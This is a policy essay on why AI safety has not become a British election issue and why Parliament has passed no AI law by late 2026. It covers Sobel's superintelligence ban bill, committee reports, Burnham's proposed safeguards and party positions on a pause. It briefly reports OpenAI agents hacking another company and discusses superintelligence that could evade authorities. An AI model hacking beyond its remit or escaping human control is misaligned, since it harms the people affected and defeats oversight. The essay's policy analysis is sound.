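A policy can have the support of most voters and still have almost no effect on an election. Suppose a voter scores two parties out of ten on each issue, then multiplies each score by how much the issue matters to them. In this invented example, the cost of living has a weight of 10 and AI has a weight of 1. If Party A scores one mark higher on the cost of living, it leads by 10 points, and Party B can draw level only by scoring ten on AI while Party A scores zero.

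AI's effect on votes depends as much on how differently voters rate the parties on it as on how much weight they give it. A voter who rates both parties the same on AI has no reason to choose between them on that issue, however much they care about it. This may be roughly the case in Britain, where supporters of all parties broadly favour regulation and few voters have reason to think one party would deliver it and another would not. By contrast, the issues voters name most often in the trackers do divide the parties' supporters. In November 2025, 89% of Reform UK supporters named immigration as an important issue, compared with 25% of Labour supporters (Ipsos, *Half see immigration as an important issue facing Britain*, 2025).

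A small group of voters could still matter because so many seats are close. The Straits Times' *Labour regains lead as Nigel Farage’s Reform slips in YouGov model* reports a YouGov projection based on interviews with 14,000 people between 23 August and 18 September 2026. It put Labour on 24% of the vote, Reform UK on 22% and the Conservatives on 21%, with the winner less than five points ahead in more than a third of seats. In a constituency where 45,000 people vote, a five-point lead is 2,250 votes, so the result would change if 1,126 people, or 2.5% of voters, switched from the leading party to the runner-up. AI could change a result this way only if the people who switched over it mostly moved in the same direction, which would require them to see a difference between the parties.

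## Why has concern in Parliament not yet produced an AI law?

Ministers decide which bills get enough time to become law, and no government has given that time to a bill on the most powerful AI systems. MPs and peers have repeatedly asked for such a law, but they disagree about what it should cover. At the start of December 2026, Andy Burnham's government was relying on voluntary testing in Britain and seeking an international agreement, and it had not promised an AI law.

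### From promise to postponement

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won, but Keir Starmer's government never introduced a bill. A party supporter who wanted one blamed "competing priorities" in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025).

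The government's desire for economic growth is probably the main reason there is no AI law yet. Hansen, who criticises the policy from the left in the magazine Chartist, says that the pledge to regulate AI gave way to a "Regulating for Growth" Bill under Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and that Starmer signed a technology deal with Donald Trump. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign in December 2025 urging Starmer to resist American pressure and tighten the rules. Kendall's department insisted that AI was already regulated.

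The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave MPs a fuller version of this answer on 20 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). He said the government was building expertise in AISI, developing an "assurance" sector (firms that check AI systems for others), and regulating AI at the point of use. This last policy means that a bank or hospital that uses AI must follow the rules for its own sector, but no special law governs how a company develops the underlying model.

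Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, gave AI more prominence but kept most of the existing policy. He gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, although he later told MPs he "had to be persuaded", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. In his September speech to Labour's conference, he promised to put AI "centre-stage" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Hansen notes that Burnham did not mention the manifesto's promise of a law.

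### Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a Private Member's Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. In the speech reported in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel said nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

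This bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, whereas people usually define it by how intelligent it is. It covers any AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can overpower, evade or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition would exclude a system that outperformed every scientist but could not escape the authorities, and include a much narrower one that could incapacitate the police.

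The full draft, published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would also restrict work that might lead to superintelligence. (The version before Parliament may differ in its details.)

- Anyone who developed a superintelligent system, either intentionally or recklessly, would commit a crime. So would anyone who deployed or operated one.
- Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are and how much they use.
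- Developers would have to take precautions against improving four abilities in their systems: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
- Trying to create AI that carries out AI research largely by itself, without a person approving each main stage, would be a crime.
- Individuals could face life imprisonment for the most serious offences. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally order the destruction of the system.

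These restrictions would affect AI companies well before anyone built a superintelligence. If a developer's work made a model materially better at hacking, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had unreasonably ignored the risk. But new models keep getting better at hacking, and Anthropic told MPs in October that its Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of security vulnerabilities a month. An MP could therefore want a ban on superintelligence and still think this bill goes too far.

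The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel presented it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not consider the bill the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against threats to national security.

The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. There appears to be no published report of the outcome. Downing Street's announcement on AI two and a half weeks later does not mention the bill.

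A bill like Sobel's can fail without a vote. On Fridays set aside for Private Members' Bills, bills near the end of the list often get no debate. They can then proceed only if nobody objects, so one MP can stop a bill by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs doing this to one bill after another, including bills on ticket sales and abusive lawsuits. If an MP blocked Sobel's bill this way, the objection would not show what most MPs thought of it.

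### A treaty and two committee reports

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister under Starmer, responded to the warnings from Anthropic researchers in September with an open letter to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He asked for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", LBC reported. Jones's wording allows superintelligence to be developed under international rules, whereas Sobel wants to stop anyone from developing it.

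Later that month, Jones urged the government to sign a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and compulsory testing of the most advanced models before release, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany and Canada, but the UK, the United States and China had not signed.

Two parliamentary committees have since asked for a domestic law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers chaired by Sobel, reported on 14 September. It proposed an AI bill that would place heavier duties on riskier systems and ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A single independent body would write codes of practice and penalise companies. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* explains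 that the committee was concerned about loss of control, but also about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed in November with a report called *Guardrails for Growth*. In October it had questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes an OpenAI executive who cited the company's decision to scrap the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model as proof that it takes safety seriously. But the committee heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, so one company's caution does not oblige the others to be cautious.

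The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's proposals. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. The committee also wanted compulsory incident reporting and better protection for whistleblowers.

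| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Main aim | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | 8 September | Prohibit superintelligence and restrict work that could lead to it | Ministers and criminal courts |
| Jones's letter | September | Agree international rules for developing superintelligence safely | Not specified in the published extracts |
| Human rights committee | 14 September | Regulate AI according to its risks and ban some uses | A single independent oversight body |
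| Business committee | November | Make developers of high-risk systems prove their safety claims | A new regulator, separate from AISI |

### How much support do the signatures show?

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. There are 650 MPs and roughly 800 peers, so 70 signatories are about 5% of Parliament. Even if all of them had been MPs, they would have been only 11% of the Commons.

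Stan names Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians among the signatories but does not give the number from each party, so the letter shows that support crosses party lines but not how evenly it is spread. Fifteen signatories were former ministers, at least a fifth of the total. Former ministers know how government works and are free to criticise it, while serving ministers could not have signed even if they agreed with the letter.

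ControlAI's own list of supporters is longer, but it includes people outside Westminster. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a sympathetic assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 125 signatories by May 2026. Of these, 93 were in Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The 93 made up about 6% of Parliament, and the MPs among them about 7% of the Commons. Supporters named on ControlAI's website include the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, the Conservative John Whittingdale and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones.

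The statement on ControlAI's list is milder than the September letter because it calls for binding regulation rather than a ban. Some people may have signed the statement but found the letter too strong, so the difference between the statement's 93 names and the letter's just over 70 does not indicate falling support.

ControlAI gathered its 125 names through just over 160 meetings, so it has probably never spoken to most MPs. A list of volunteers cannot show how the others would vote. Committee reports are better evidence of what MPs think after hearing from both critics and companies, but a select committee usually has only about a dozen members. Only a representative survey of MPs or a free vote would show what the Commons thinks of a ban.

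### What Burnham proposed in November

On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read out parts of a letter from AISI, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

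10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four safeguards on which he wants international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

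Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree these as a "Manchester Compact". Their leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. The committee could make it easier to coordinate departments that had shared responsibility for AI, but it cannot make law.

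None of this commits the government to a domestic AI law. The announcement promises only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was already considering. It would toughen security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures could limit the damage from an attack carried out with AI, such as the one Burnham said had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions. But they would neither require companies to test new models nor allow a regulator to stop their release.

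Burnham's second and third safeguards closely match what the business committee wanted, since both involve reporting incidents and letting outsiders check developers' work. But the committee wanted to compel companies, while Burnham has asked them to be "transparent and responsible" and offered AISI's help.

The government has not ruled out legislation. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone". He did not say what would make a law necessary.

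### Why ministers have not acted

The most immediate obstacle is that the government controls Parliament's timetable, so backbenchers can rarely get a bill through without its help. Each session of Parliament begins with a King's Speech, which lists the bills ministers plan to introduce. The current session began in May 2026, and the next is unlikely to begin before late 2027, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a website for articles by law firms. The business committee asked for its bill to be introduced in that next session. Even if ministers accepted the whole proposal, the law would probably not take effect until 2028.

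Ministers could act sooner, because they can introduce bills that were not in the King's Speech and amend bills that Parliament is already considering. Sobel had tried to amend the cyber security bill before he proposed his ban. His amendment, described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, would have let ministers turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency and let operators challenge the decision in the High Court. Only 11 MPs supported it, though they included both Labour and Conservative members.

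ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords in September. The government rejected the idea. The Mondaq analysis defends international action by arguing that a kill switch works only if countries agree when to use it. That is partly right, because Britain could shut down a data centre on its own territory, but copies of the same system might keep running abroad.

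Ministers also have to weigh a law against growth and good relations with the United States. Before his first meeting with Trump in September, Burnham said that he was looking for a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more safeguards, and that he wanted to assure Trump of this. Jones, who wants compulsory testing, acknowledged that AISI's special access to American models gives the government a reason to stay in step with Washington. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* warned in July that Britain could lose access to important technology "at the whim of its partners". A law that angered the US government might therefore put that access at risk, as well as investment.

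The business committee believes that regulation and growth can go together, because firms, especially small ones, will adopt AI more readily if they trust it. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But the calculation does not show whether a safety law would increase or reduce that gain.

Delaying a law has also carried little electoral risk, since AI has not been among voters' main concerns. Even at the Labour Party's September conference, delegates never debated a motion on AI that trade unions had got onto the priority list. Organisers cited a lack of time, which Hansen attributes to how they managed the agenda. The unions had wanted an independent regulator too, mainly to protect workers.

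The last obstacle is that people who want an AI law want it for different reasons. Sobel wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. The human rights committee also wants to protect people from unfair decisions and intrusive uses, and the unions want workers to have a say before their employers introduce AI. Some parliamentarians have doubted the most serious warnings. In February 2024, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a Lords committee called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and wanted the government to concentrate on more immediate risks. That was long before the incidents of 2026, and some of its members might no longer agree.

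There is less disagreement about testing. Even the Lords committee wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. Jones and the business committee want them too, and the human rights committee complained that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop dangerous ones. A short bill on testing could attract support from most of these groups, though it would not satisfy those who want a ban. It would also be similar to a law that most voters said they supported in 2025, which would require proof of safety. The lack of an agreed proposal is therefore a better explanation for why Parliament has not passed a comprehensive AI law than for why ministers have not offered a modest one.

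### The government's case for waiting

Narayan's October speech made the best case for building expertise before passing laws. He compared AI with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors. On this view, an AI law would achieve little without people who understand the systems, and AISI already has more than 100 technical experts.

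The comparison also supports the government's critics. Parliament created the factory inspectors by law and gave them the power to enter factories. AISI has the experts, but it can examine a model only if the company agrees.

Voluntary testing has nevertheless worked in some cases. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Companies may share more with a body that cannot punish them, and a strict law could lead an American company to keep its models out of Britain. Companies also sometimes slow development by choice. On the day of Burnham's appearance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

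But a company can withdraw its cooperation. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. A law might not have given the institute access to a model that the company kept in the United States, but it could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain, which a voluntary system cannot do.

The government also argues that no country can control AI alone. Narayan pointed out that companies increasingly distribute capable models openly, so a British ban would not stop people abroad from developing or copying them. Britain has some influence in negotiations. AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, and Burnham has offered other countries its expertise.

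This is a strong argument against relying on a British law alone, but a weaker one against having a British law. Britain can regulate the companies that operate in it while it seeks a wider agreement, and the business committee warned ministers not to let negotiations delay safeguards at home. The negotiations may also fail. Hansen notes that the G20 decides by consensus, and Trump said in September that the only "guardrail" AI needs is a strong and smart president. If the United States refuses to sign, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an international agreement nor its own AI law, unless ministers start preparing a law before then.

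## How could a British party turn AI safety into an election issue?

A party could make AI safety an election issue by demanding something specific that its main rivals refuse, such as a pause in the development of superintelligence, soon after an incident puts AI in the news. The Liberal Democrats came closest in September 2026, when their leader, Ed Davey, called for a treaty to impose such a pause. By the start of December, no larger party appeared to have adopted his demand or campaigned against it.

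### From an incident to a vote

An issue usually has to pass through five steps before it affects an election.

1. An accident, a cyberattack or a public warning makes people pay more attention to AI.
2. A party's leaders decide that a clear position on AI would win them votes.
3. They make a demand that voters can tell apart from other parties' policies.
4. Rival parties ignore the demand, adopt it or oppose it.
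5. If the parties disagree openly, their supporters take sides, many of them by following their own leaders.

Many incidents drew attention to AI in 2026. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He may have been thinking of politicians and journalists, because AI was still not among voters' main concerns.

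Attention to AI safety does not by itself give a party a reason to act. In *Political Entrepreneurs*, De Vries and Hobolt (2020) call a party an issue entrepreneur if it promotes an issue that the main parties have neglected and takes a different position from them. A party that merely says AI should be safe does not qualify, because every other party would say the same.

In their account, issue entrepreneurs are mostly parties that have never governed, because they have the least to lose from disrupting existing party competition. They do best with an issue that splits a large party, because its leaders cannot respond without angering some of their own side. Europe split the Conservatives in this way, and AI could split Labour, since one Labour MP has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence while Labour ministers want Britain to adopt AI faster.

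The Liberal Democrats only partly fit this description because they governed in coalition from 2010 to 2015. Reform UK and the Greens fit better, but neither appears to have made the most powerful AI systems a campaign issue.

### Ignore, match or oppose

*Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid, 2005) studied how large parties in Western Europe responded when green, radical right and regional parties raised new issues. A large party that ignores an issue suggests to voters that the issue is unimportant. One that adopts the small party's position draws attention to the issue but offers voters a bigger party with the same policy. One that opposes the position also draws attention to the issue, and strengthens the small party's reputation as its champion. Meguid found that small parties tended to lose votes when large parties ignored the issue or adopted their position, and to gain votes when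 large parties opposed it.

Britain's larger parties have sometimes succeeded in winning back voters by matching a smaller party's position, but not always. The Greens won about 15% of the vote in the 1989 European election. The larger parties then gave the environment more attention, and the Greens fell to about 0.5% in the 1992 general election. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because people are more willing to vote for small parties in European elections. In 2013 the Conservatives promised the referendum on EU membership that the UK Independence Party (UKIP) wanted. But voters already associated the issue with UKIP, which still won 12.6% of the vote in 2015.

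The rivals' response also determines what kind of issue AI safety becomes. If Labour and the Conservatives both promised a pause, AI safety would remain a valence issue, and the parties would compete over who could negotiate the best treaty. If one of them argued that a pause would make Britain poorer and help China, AI safety would become a position issue.

A party can gain votes by opposing a popular policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of voters would choose a party by its position on a pause, and that 60% of this group want one. If only Party A promises a pause, it can win 3% of all voters. If Party B promises the same, the two split those voters evenly and B gets 1.5%. If B opposes the pause, it wins the other 40% of the group, or 2% of all voters.

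Party B therefore does better by opposing the pause, unless more than two-thirds of the group want one. This assumes that voters who disagree with both parties would choose a third party or stay at home. If they split evenly between A and B instead, Party B would do better by supporting the pause too whenever a majority wanted one. The first assumption is more realistic in Britain because voters have other parties to choose from.

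On this reasoning, a party would be unwise to oppose AI regulation in general, since so few voters want less of it. It could more easily oppose a pause, because probably only a small majority of voters support a pause or something stricter. However, people who would change their vote over AI may be much keener on a pause than everyone else.

### Do voters follow their party on AI?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether voters change their minds about AI regulation when told where the parties stand. Surveys that find a gap between parties, such as Hatz and colleagues' survey of American local officials, cannot show whether cues from party leaders caused it.

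The closest experiment on AI, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), tested whether Americans would excuse their own party for using AI deceptively. Researchers told some participants that Democratic candidates had done this and others that Republican candidates had. The news increased support for strict regulation, including a halt to AI development, but did not significantly damage the responsible party's reputation. However, participants learned only how a party had used AI, not what its leaders thought the law should be.

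The same study suggests that party leaders may have room to manoeuvre. Of 1,477 people who clearly preferred the Republicans, 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately for the time being. On a seven-point scale from a strong focus on safety to a strong focus on innovation, they averaged 3.1, slightly towards safety. A Republican leader who campaigned either for or against a moratorium would start with many supporters who disagreed.

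Research on nanotechnology suggests that opinions about a new technology can divide as people learn more. Kahan and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, surveyed about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little about engineering at the scale of atoms. People with different cultural values gave similar answers if they received no further information, but those who first read a balanced account of the risks and benefits disagreed sharply. The experiment did not involve party cues, but it shows that early agreement about a technology may only reflect how little people have thought about it.

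The nearest evidence on party cues concerns energy. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014) found that party endorsements changed how much Americans supported an energy law. The effect weakened when people heard that some members of each party supported the law. In Britain, politicians from several parties have signed the same letters on superintelligence, which may make it harder for any leader to turn the subject into a test of party loyalty. British voters also have less reason than Americans to follow a party on AI, since they have more parties to choose from and have heard little about it from most of them.

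### Where the parties stood at the start of December 2026

| Party | Most recent clear position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Humans must stay in control of AI; seek a G20 agreement | 30 November 2026 |
| Liberal Democrats | A treaty to pause superintelligence and an international safety agency | 22 September 2026 |
| Conservatives | AI is a danger to security and needs more attention from ministers | 23 July 2026 |
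| Reform UK | No party policy found; one MP's essay favours data centres and national sovereignty | Mid-2026 |
| Greens | Precautionary regulation and protection for artists | 2024 manifesto |
| SNP | No party policy found; some of its politicians signed the letter for a superintelligence ban | 11 September 2026 |

Labour's tone has changed more than its policy. While Starmer was prime minister, Liz Kendall told RUSI, a defence think tank, that failing to take advantage of AI would be a "betrayal of British talent and British interests". In February 2026 Lord Leong, speaking for the government, promised peers legislation "where necessary" but "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). By 6 July the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, was warning against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without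 rules*, 2026).

Some of Burnham's ministers have sounded more alarmed about AI than others. Louise Haigh, the de facto deputy prime minister, told trade unionists in a mid-September speech that the government had a "solemn duty" to reduce the risks (LBC, *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said ministers should be neither complacent nor "hyperbolic".

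The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material could be sued by the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A rival party could easily present Narayan's remark as complacent, particularly after a serious incident.

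The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called AI "a clear and present danger" to security during Burnham's first week in office, after OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked another company (LBC, *Badenoch criticises move to close department and put ‘one guy in Cabinet’*). She criticised Burnham for closing the technology department and leaving AI to one minister, but did not propose a law, a treaty or a pause. This is valence politics, because she accepted that the government should protect the country but disputed whether Burnham was competent to do it.

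The last Conservative government gave existing regulators responsibility for AI in their own fields. In *The Question the Machine Asks*, Towler treats this as an approach to regulation and finds no Conservative view on what AI is for. He is sympathetic to Reform UK, so he has a reason to criticise the Conservatives, but Badenoch's remarks do not offer such a view either.

Towler mainly discusses an essay by the Reform UK MP Danny Kruger. By Towler's account, Kruger thinks AI is changing the conditions of national life, much as electricity did. He accepts that American companies will dominate AI for decades, and wants Britain to become so useful to them that each side depends on the other. That requires data centres, which he would power with more gas and nuclear energy, and with renewables where they work. Towler also takes from the essay the principle that people should refuse machines that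 will not serve them. One MP's essay does not commit the party, and Towler's account, including this principle, does not establish whether Reform UK would support a pause.

The Greens' manifesto predates the events of 2026, so it is a poor guide to how they would respond to a proposed ban. SNP politicians signed the September letter as individuals. The SNP could campaign for a stricter law without having to write one, because Westminster controls product safety and data protection.

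### What Davey proposed

Davey spoke to his party's conference in Brighton on 22 September, about two weeks after the Anthropic researcher's resignation. He called for a global treaty to "press pause" on superintelligent AI. Nation.Cymru's *Welsh MP warns AI future cannot be left to ‘cartel’* says the pause would last while countries set up international regulation. It would not apply to other AI, which the party wants Britain to use for medicine, science and growth. The published accounts do not define superintelligence, so it is unclear which systems companies would have to stop developing.

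He also proposed an International AI Safety Agency based in the UK. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not diverting material to weapons. But the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept those inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency with the same powers might therefore have the least authority over the two countries that most need oversight because they have the most advanced AI companies.

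Ed Davey describes the problem as "fundamentally one about power", which he considers too concentrated (Alencar, 2026, *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*). The Hungarian tabloid Borsonline reports that he also compared AI with nuclear weapons and said the world could not expect Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman or Elon Musk to save it (*Atomkatasztrófával ér fel az AI?*, 2026). Giving voters someone to blame makes an abstract danger easier to campaign on, and the best-rated messages in the British dial test also named someone to blame.

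Davey's emphasis on power also connects AI to issues his party already campaigns on. In *Ed Davey speech on Europe*, he included "billionaire tech barons" among the threats that Britain should face alongside its European neighbours. His party complained in its policy paper that 55% of central government organisations keep more than 60% of their digital infrastructure with two American cloud companies. He also attacked Burnham's new technology deal with the United States for making Britain "more dependent on a Trump administration in the pocket of the tech bros".

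A voter who likes Trump, or who thinks American investment will create jobs, may reject Davey's version of the argument while sharing his fear of superintelligence. Davey may attract more attention than a campaigner who discusses only loss of control, but he may also make AI safety look like a cause for people who already dislike Trump and large companies.

On the same day in New York, Burnham told the United Nations that elected governments, not technology companies, should make the fundamental decisions about AI. The Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reports that he promised to seek one set of global principles, and that officials had told AI companies Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new models. By 30 November he also wanted independent experts to check developers' work, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Labour had come close to the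 Liberal Democrats on international rules and outside inspection, and the main remaining difference was the pause.

### Who would gain?

The Liberal Democrats have a lot to gain from a distinctive policy and little to lose. They can demand a treaty without having to negotiate it or raise taxes. Most of the seats they won in 2024 had been Conservative, so Badenoch's response matters more there than Burnham's. If she opposed a pause, Liberal Democrat candidates could offer voters a clear local choice, but if she ignored it, they would have to persuade voters that the subject mattered.

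The Greens could make a similar demand, which might appeal to former Labour voters who worry about AI. If both parties competed for these voters, they would split them unless one demanded something stronger, such as a permanent ban. This competition could push both parties towards more extreme policies without winning either many more voters.

The danger for Labour is an incident that people blame on the government. In a speech on 12 October, reported in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that attackers would breach Britain's cyber defences. Six weeks later, an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. An opposition party can exploit this without an AI policy of its own, by asking what ministers did between the warning and the attack. That would give it a short-term advantage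 on the issue, which Petrocik calls a "lease".

Burnham can protect himself by involving other parties in AI policy. On 9 September he offered "colleagues on all sides of the House" a part in the government's discussions about AI, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). An opposition leader who has joined those discussions will find it harder to attack their results. In November he also praised Rishi Sunak, a former Conservative prime minister, for founding AISI. Burnham can also respond to demands by spending public money, which an opposition party cannot do. 10 Downing Street pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

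A party that puts growth or close American ties first might gain by opposing a pause. It could promise data centres, investment and cheaper energy to the minority who dislike strict rules, and accuse its rivals of leaving the technology to China. Trump has called warnings about the danger to humanity a "hoax". If a British leader said the same, the parties would be openly divided, which is when voters follow their own party most strongly. But Reform UK could make Kruger's case for data centres without denying the danger, and someone who cares about national sovereignty could reasonably fear a system that no government controls.

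Labour could also side with growth. Any minister who wants to resist a pause could use Kendall's argument that Britain would be "left at its mercy and whim" if it retreated from AI. Similarly, in *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, a LabourList contributor takes AI's extreme risks seriously but argues that Britain depends too much on American technology investment to simply resist AI. The contributor argues that Britain should instead share out the gains and protect workers, because a country that shut itself off would lose its influence over the companies.

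### Choosing what to campaign on

A party can campaign on AI without mentioning loss of control, and other subjects would divide voters along different lines.

| Subject | Possible demand | Likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Pause or ban superintelligence | Caution against growth and American ties |
| Jobs | Tax firms that replace workers with AI | Workers' protection against business costs |
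| Data centres | Restrict building or require clean power | Residents and the environment against growth |
| Children | Put stricter duties on online platforms | Protection against free expression |
| Copyright | Make AI companies pay for creative work | Artists and publishers against AI developers |

Jobs are the easiest subject to fit into the traditional contest between left and right. Labour's links with the trade unions give it an advantage, and Haigh has already promised that workers, "not just shareholders or tech bros", should benefit when AI makes them more productive. But the government she was speaking for also wants companies to adopt AI quickly, and a campaign for a tax on automation would force Labour to decide which aim mattered more.

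Data centres may divide a party's national leaders from its local candidates. A leader can welcome a data centre for the investment while the local candidate opposes it because of its demand for water, land or electricity. The Greens could combine this opposition with concern about the climate, whereas Kruger wants more data centres and more gas power. Hansen, writing from the Labour left, lists data centres alongside job losses, data theft and a possible financial crash among the harms of the current AI boom. A party that adopted his whole list would attract people with many different complaints, but could struggle to say which law it wanted first.

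Labour and Reform UK already disagree about the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms protect children from harmful material. *Science, Innovation and Technology Secretary Liz Kendall’s Speech at Labour Party Conference* (Kendall, 2025) attacked Reform UK for wanting to scrap it. Reform UK could oppose the Act and still support a treaty on superintelligence. But if Labour combined child safety and the treaty in one "AI safety" campaign, some Reform UK supporters might oppose the treaty because they associated it with online censorship.

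Narayan cited copyright law as a reason not to pass a bill, arguing that it prevents anyone from building superintelligence in Britain. If ministers relaxed that law to help AI companies, they would remove this restriction. Musicians and publishers could then join campaigners who fear loss of control, although the musicians and publishers want to be paid for their work and don't necessarily want the research to end.

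Some campaigners want to keep these subjects apart. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban on superintelligent AI would leave companies free to develop AI for defence, science and economic growth. A narrow demand suits him because ControlAI, which he runs, needs signatures from politicians who disagree about nearly everything else. A party leader has the opposite incentive, since a demand that every party can accept wins a party few votes.

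### Why AI may never divide the parties

LBC's *Ed Davey vows Lib Dems will ‘fight’ against cynicism and division* suggests that even Davey gave AI only a small part in his appeal to voters. The report of his conference speech is mostly about his attack on Farage and a plan to let people earn £15,000 before paying income tax, with one sentence on the proposed treaty. If the leader with the most distinctive AI policy still emphasises tax, his strategists presumably expect tax to win more votes. Journalists also choose what to report, and a party cannot give its supporters a cue if its policy doesn't reach the news.

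The parties may also agree too much for AI safety to become an election issue. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that his four principles echoed many of the committee's. Badenoch and Burnham both call AI a security threat. If the government keeps adopting popular parts of its rivals' proposals, the parties may have little left to campaign on except competence. Voters could disagree about which party is more competent and still agree on what the law should be.

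This argument is strong while the discussion stays general. Politicians can all favour human control without saying whether they would stop a profitable project, offend an American president or send a developer to prison. A serious proposal for a pause would force them to choose, and the published statements of the Conservatives and Reform UK give little idea of what either party would do.

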